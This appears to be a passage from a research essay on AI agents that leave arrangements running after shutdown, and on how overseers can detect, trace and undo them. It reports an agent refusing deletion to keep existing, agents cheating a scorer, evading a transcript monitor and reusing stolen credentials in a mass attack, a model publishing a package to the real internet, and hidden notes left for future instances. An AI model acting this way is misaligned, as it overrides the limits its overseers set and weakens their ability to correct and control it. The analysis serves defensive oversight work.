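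Ash seems to have left its scripts running through carelessness. They did what the researcher had asked, and Ash didn't try to hide or protect them. Another conversation might suggest a stronger motive. A researcher with a legitimate privacy complaint pressed Ash for larger and larger concessions, and it eventually agreed to leave the Discord server. But it refused to delete its whole memory file, saying it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent".

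What Ash wrote about its own existence is weak evidence of what it would do to preserve itself, even though it sounds like a desire to continue. Ash had good reason to refuse anyway, because the file was part of its owner's set-up and the person demanding its deletion was not the owner. Ash also agreed to stay on the server as soon as its owner told it to.

Mythos 5 seems to have published the PyPI package to reach the hidden text and complete its task, and there is no sign that it tried to keep the package available for longer. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own in any of the three incidents, but it was judging its own models and was still discussing an independent review with METR when it published these findings. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had recognised that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that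 it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. In another of the incidents, Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was real. An agent can do a lot of damage while pursuing an assigned task, even if it has no aim of its own.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' strongest motive seems to have been learning about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and it was the main motive for about 60. Eighty-nine expressed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The agents believed a check would read their transcripts and were trying to get past it, but OpenAI was not running that check. They had already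 found a simpler way to cheat that would have earned them a perfect score.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could permanently end their runs, to gather information for the others, so a desire to pass their own tests does not explain everything these agents did. One agent agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left, and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they thought they had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to cooperate with others in certain situations, which might explain some of this behavior.

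These agents were prepared to stop, but they still tried to influence what happened next. They resemble the agent in the earlier example, which never resists shutdown but pays for an order that will arrive afterwards.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version. In some tests, the model left hidden notes for future instances of itself to try to undermine its developers' intentions. It also tried to write programs that would spread by themselves. Apollo advised against releasing that version, though it thought the attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

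Many of the scenarios were extreme, and some strongly pushed the model to pursue a particular goal. Anthropic said that the early version was too ready to follow harmful instructions in its prompt, and that the company had largely corrected this before release. The notes show that a model could come up with the idea of passing on a goal to later instances, but not that it would do so in ordinary use or for a goal that nobody had given it. They are also close to copying, since they were meant for other instances of the model.

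None of these cases shows an agent setting something up so that its own goal would outlast its shutdown. In July, agents did deliberately set up scripts to work after their own runs ended. But the scripts were part of the shared effort to cheat on a test, reported to agents that were still running, and would have been useless once the test was over.

This is only partly reassuring, because nobody seems to have looked specifically for such arrangements. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across their transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people, evading security checks and helping other agents, but none for arrangements meant to last beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Several agents that knew their runs were ending passed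 on what they had learned. The attack's main coordinators apparently had no such warning, so we don't know what they would have left behind if they had known.

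## What can overseers detect, trace and undo?

To deal with a lasting arrangement, an overseer has to notice it, trace it to an agent and that agent's deployer, and end it. Succeeding at one does not guarantee the others. Anyone can read a public smart contract and see how much money it holds, but there may be no way to stop it. The garden centre could cancel its agent's poster contract with a phone call and a modest payment, but only if somebody there knew about it. A changed opinion is hard to detect or reverse, and the person who holds it may not remember where it came from.

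The July attack on Hugging Face was detected and traced on different days. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but staff saw no link to Hugging Face. They found the link on 20 July, when credentials that the agents had stored on another company's service matched some that Hugging Face had already replaced.

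Ending the activity took longer. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, stopped six of the agents' programs and disabled 311 repositories that had carried their messages. By 23 July the staff believed they had shut down everything running on that family of models, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model had found signing material that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used it to regain administrator access. Deleting accounts would not have kept such agents out for long while that material remained.

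Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws.

### Limits before the agent acts

Overseers can deal with an arrangement most easily before it exists. A deployer can cap an agent's spending, require a person to sign contracts, and hold packages and public posts for review. It can also make the agent request scheduled jobs through a service that rejects any job without an end date. These limits work only if something other than the agent enforces them, such as the wallet or the scheduler.

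Whether a spending cap stops a long contract depends partly on what the cap counts. A cap of $100 a week would not stop a poster contract at $25 a month, although the contract commits the garden centre to $600 over two years. A cap on total commitments would count the whole $600 when the agent tried to sign.

Holding actions for approval takes up the user's time and sometimes blocks things the user wanted. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* for Fo, a personal assistant made by their own company, Wajo AI. They built a simulated world of businesses and people, with traps in which an assistant might do something its user had not agreed to. Each trap had a matching control case in which the same action was right.

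| System | Trap runs without a violation | Questions answered by the user, per trap run | Control runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models with basic instructions | 59–75% | 0.23–0.50 | 94–95% |
| Fo without its guardrails | 88% | 0.77 | 93% |
| Fo | 94% | 0.82 | 91% |

All the systems in the table had the same tools, and most of the improvement came from Fo's additions to the model other than its guardrails. The guardrails, which hold or edit messages before they are sent, added about six points with very few extra questions. This is encouraging, but the company has an interest in its own product doing well, and the simulated user answered every question promptly.

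In one trap, a vendor asked the assistant to set up a monthly reminder in the user's name, a small but lasting arrangement. The model with basic instructions often agreed, while Fo refused even without its guardrails. But Olieslagers and colleagues found that this kind of judgement varied from run to run, and that Fo still committed its user to things when no guardrail covered the situation. A guardrail that covers only emails will not stop an agent from accepting a recurring meeting.

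*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Three command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands. Four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as payments. On six business platforms, an event such as a new email could start an agent that then worked without human involvement. A person would have to set those agents' limits when designing them, because nobody would be there to approve a scheduled job later.

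### Logs inside and outside the agent

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes what investigators need to reconstruct what an agent did. The log should include all inputs and outputs of the model, including its written reasoning, and of the software around it. For each tool, it should record what the agent tried to do, how it got access, and what state the tool was in before and afterwards. For example, the log should show whether the agent used its deployer's account or opened one of its own, because an arrangement that depends on the agent's own account will survive the closure of the deployer's.

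Logs help only if someone reads them. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. Evidence of the earliest, from April, had been in the transcripts for about three months.

Many logs don't last that long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. A scheduled job with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each month will probably keep running for years after such a log is deleted. A deployer could delete the conversation after a month but keep a short record of each thing the agent created for as long as that thing exists.

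When an agent runs a script, the agent's own log shows the command but not which files the script opened or which computers it contacted. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records its network traffic and system calls from outside. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Scripts have to make these requests too, so the tool records the requests whether or not the agent mentions them.

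AgentSpy then summarizes each run by listing the commands, files and network hosts involved, with a count for each. In one run, the agent's log recorded a database lookup of seven titles as a single action, but that action involved 35 connections.

Bühler and colleagues gave three models 77 tasks, three times each, and kept the 88 task-model pairs in which all three attempts passed the task's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's reports and flagged 16 of the 88 pairs (18.2 per cent) because at least one attempt included activity unrelated to the task. Eleven of the 16 involved one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. An agent contacted an online service it didn't need in eight pairs, read the files used to grade it in six, and explored the machine in five. Some pairs included more than one of these.

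The result shows that an agent can pass every test and still do things nobody asked for. We can't use it to estimate how often agents leave lasting arrangements, because none of the three kinds of activity was a lasting arrangement. The researchers also used differences between attempts to help identify unrelated activity, and this comparison would miss an unwanted job that an agent left behind every time.

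A second experiment comes closer. Bühler and colleagues planted an instruction in the guidance for five tasks, telling agents to run a malicious script, and checked the system calls against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. Agents carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs. The rules caught 14 of these and raised no false alarms in the experiment's other 32 runs. All four misses came from one script, which added the address of a hostile code store to a project's settings and would do no harm until the agent later sent code there. This attack most resembled a lasting arrangement of the five, and the rules missed it every time. Bühler and colleagues suggest a custom rule for tasks in which an agent has no reason to add such an address.

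AgentSpy also stops recording when the run ends. It could record an agent scheduling an email job, but not the emails going out the next morning.

### Nine real alerts and twenty false ones

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agent sessions and 10 of them leave an unrequested arrangement. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of the other sessions will give 9 true alerts and about 20 false ones, so only about 31 per cent of its alerts are real.

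| Sessions in 1,000 that leave an unrequested arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 10 | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 20 | 4% |

If a person needs 20 minutes to check each alert, they will spend nearly ten hours on the middle case and find nine arrangements. In the last case, they will spend seven hours and find one at most, and staff may well stop taking the alerts seriously.

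A second check on the sessions that the first one flagged would make the alerts much more reliable. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 true alerts and 0.4 false ones would remain, so 95 per cent of the alerts would be real. However, the two checks together would miss two arrangements instead of one. Checks that rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so the second should use something different, such as the user's original request.

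AgentSpy raised no false alarms in 32 runs, but this does not show that it would do better than the monitor in the example. A monitor with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate would also raise none in 32 such runs about half the time.

A monitor also needs a record of what the user asked for, because the operating system can't distinguish a daily bulletin that the company ordered from one that nobody wanted. If 200 of the 1,000 sessions leave something running at the user's request, a monitor that reports everything left running will raise 200 unnecessary alerts. When the request is unclear, as it often was in SABench, somebody has to ask the user. The 90 per cent detection rate is also optimistic for an agent that gains from hiding what it leaves.

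### Whose agent was it?

An administrator who finds an unfamiliar email job on a server needs to know which agent created it and who was responsible for that agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes identifiers that belong to one agent from partial identifiers, which only narrow the possibilities to a group. A model's name is usually a partial identifier, because thousands of agents may run on the same model. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people first attributed the attack to one or two agents, before METR's review put the number at about 700.

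*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends giving each instance of an agent a persistent identifier linked to the person or organisation it works for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes several ways to do this. An agent can carry a token like those software services use, with its model, version and provider added. It can take its identity from the session of the user it acts for. Or it can have a unique identifier that it keeps across services. Using the user's session makes it easy to find the responsible user, but does not settle what happens to the agent's authority when the user logs out.

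At the end of 2025, seven of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied published fixed identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six looked like an ordinary person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system.

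Signed requests identify an agent only while it is running. If the agent leaves behind a script that sends emails after shutdown, those emails carry the name of the company's account. The harness could make them traceable by attaching the agent's identifier to everything the agent creates, for instance in the description of a scheduled job or the reference field of an order. The harness should do this automatically, because an agent that is careless or has something to hide would leave the identifier off. This method can't label people the agent has persuaded to support it.

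Finding the deployer may not settle who is responsible. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 survey, reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility for an agent that exceeds its mandate. American contract law usually binds a deployer to an order its agent places, so the gap matters more for harm to people who have no contract with the deployer.

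### A list at shutdown

Before stopping an agent, its deployer could list everything the agent has created, with an owner and an end date for each item. The garden centre's list might look like this.

| Item | Owner after shutdown | End date | How to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily email script and its access key | Marketing manager | 31 December | Delete the job and revoke the key |
| Rented server | IT manager | End of this month | Save the logs, then close the account |
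| Two-year poster contract | Finance manager | Month 24 | Negotiate with the printer |
| Published software package | IT manager | Review in six months | Withdraw it and warn the people who installed it |
| Trust document drafted for a supporter | The supporter | None | Only she or a court can end the trust |

The owner has to be a person or a role in the company, since a stopped agent can't answer questions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* similarly recommends assigning accountability in advance instead of searching for one decisive culprit after something goes wrong. The company cannot end everything on the list, but it can tell the supporter that its agent suggested the trust, so she can decide whether she still wants it.

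Asking the agent for the list is a reasonable start, but the list will probably be incomplete. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair computer infrastructure, found that agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked again, but only 38.9 per cent (189 of 486) of the checks on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. All the clean-up checks came from two tasks, so the second figure is weak evidence about agents in general. In one of those tasks, agents almost always left a marker of the incident in place and passed one of 54 checks.

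A better list would draw on records from the scheduler, the cloud provider and the bank. Compiling it is much easier if each agent has its own credentials. If an agent shares an employee's login, the provider's records cannot show whether the agent or the employee created a particular server.

Zhu and Cai point out that an agent's memory, the record of its unfinished tasks and its lasting authority to act are separate. Wiping the memory may make a shutdown look thorough while leaving every access key valid. It may also destroy the best guide to what the keys were for, so overseers should list the keys before wiping it.

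Computer systems lose track of what they have created even when no agent is trying to leave anything behind. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that runs large numbers of temporary workspaces, called pods, for training agents. In a stress test, the service created 13,516 pods and its manager deleted 7,612. Of the 5,904 that remained when the job ended, at least 4,181 had no legitimate use. One cause was that when the service cancelled a request to create a pod, it skipped the usual clean-up and then requested another pod.

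The engineers fixed this partly with owner references, which record each pod's job so that the cluster can delete the pods once the job is gone. An earlier workaround that dealt only with timeouts had failed. A later expansion of the service left no surplus pods, but conditions had changed by then, so owner references may not be the only reason. *ThunderAgent* (2026) reports a similar problem in systems for running agents, where disk use rose with each finished task because nothing removed the old workspaces.

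Owner references are a good way to undo lasting arrangements. If every job, key and server is labelled with the agent session that created it, ending the session can remove them all, except those a person has chosen to keep. This method can't cancel an outside agreement, such as a contract with a printing company.

### Expiry unless a human renews

Expiry dates work even against arrangements that nobody has noticed or listed. The deployer or provider gives every key, job and server a limited life, perhaps three months, and switches it off when that time ends unless a person renews it. The agent must not be able to renew it or pass it on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that are time-limited and that agents cannot transfer. It also says that organisations need to decide whether an agent's credentials should expire, transfer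 or need fresh authorisation when the agent outlives the session that authorised it.

By the earlier formula, a job that yields a benefit b each month and has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each month has an expected total benefit of 99b. If the job stops after three months, the total is 0.99b + 0.98b + 0.97b, or about 2.9b, which is 97 per cent less. Nobody has to find the job to get this reduction.

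But owners may approve renewals without checking them. If the owner approves each renewal with probability r, the expected total becomes 2.94b/(1 − 0.97r). This is about 5.7b with r = 0.5 and about 23b with r = 0.9. A renewal notice should therefore include what the job does and who requested it, and the job should lapse unless the owner renews it. Sending hundreds of identical notices would push r towards 1.

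Expiry will also stop things that people need. A script that prepares the payroll might lapse while its owner is on holiday. Suspending a job before deleting it limits the damage, because anyone who still needs the job can have it restored the same day. If nobody complains for a month, it is probably safe to delete.

Contracts can also expire. The garden centre could let its agent sign agreements for up to three months and require a person to extend them. It could allow only smart contracts that return unspent money after a fixed date. Both rules must be in force before the agent acts, because an existing trust or smart contract keeps its own terms. Expiry cannot recover $1,500 already paid to a worker, delete a package from the machines of people who installed it, or revoke credentials stolen from another company. A convinced supporter can also keep campaigning without any credentials.

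### Checks by other organisations

An arrangement that the deployer can no longer reach still depends on other organisations. A bank can ask who controls an account, a marketplace can verify its clients, a software registry can scan new packages, and a cloud provider can require customers to provide a name and a working payment method.

In Anthropic's account of the malicious Python package, such checks slowed an agent down but did not stop it. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register an account on PyPI, and the email providers it tried first required a phone number. It could not find a free number or get money to pay for one. It eventually found a free email provider that did not require a number, and used an address from there to register. PyPI's automated scan caught the package only after other systems had run it.

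Scans like this look for malicious code, and banks look for fraud, so neither would flag a monthly poster about trees. The seven rules that researchers wrote for RentAHuman probably wouldn't either. An identity check may help more, because it gives investigators a name to start from. But the name will often be the deployer's, because the agent was using their account, and they may know nothing about the posters. Compulsory registration, as in the A-corp proposal, would have the same weakness unless it also identified the agent.

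Organisations could also learn from each other's incidents, but public records contain little of the detail they would need. Ezell and colleagues note that the main databases rely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they lack activity logs and details of the tools involved. For example, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) gives the cause of the break-ins, their dates and Anthropic's response, but omits the package and the stolen credentials.

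The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But Ezell and colleagues define an incident as an event that causes harm, which would exclude a forgotten script that wastes a little computing power. The OECD also uses the term "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm, which might cover an unrequested job with a working access key. Without reports of harmless leftovers, nobody can estimate the base rate needed to judge whether a monitor is worth running.

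### Privacy and work that is meant to last

Complete logs contain people's messages, purchases and browsing. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and keeping full ones for investigators, with longer storage for riskier work such as handling money. This is a sensible compromise for scheduled jobs and payments, where investigators may need only a record of what the agent created. Identifiers raise a similar privacy problem, because giving an agent the same identifier on every website also lets those websites build a profile of its user.

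Persuasion is harder to detect, trace and undo. To notice an agent recruiting supporters, a person or program would have to read private conversations, including many about politics, and decide which arguments went too far. This is hard to justify for ordinary conversations, given the evidence that most changes of opinion fade within months. The deployer could instead record only whom an agent contacted on its own initiative. If it later found that the agent had misled people, it could send them a correction, though it still wouldn't know whom the agent had convinced.

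Stricter controls also interfere with useful work. Fo's privacy guardrail sometimes removed details that users had asked it to share, such as travel dates, and its controls succeeded slightly less often than those of the plain models. A person who has to approve every calendar entry will soon approve them all without reading them.

Deployers could therefore match the controls to how hard an arrangement would be to end. A calendar reminder needs only an end date. A job that emails customers should have both an end date and an owner, and a person should approve any contract longer than a few months. An irrevocable payment or a smart contract without a way to recover the funds should get the closest review, because there may be nothing left to stop once the agent has acted.
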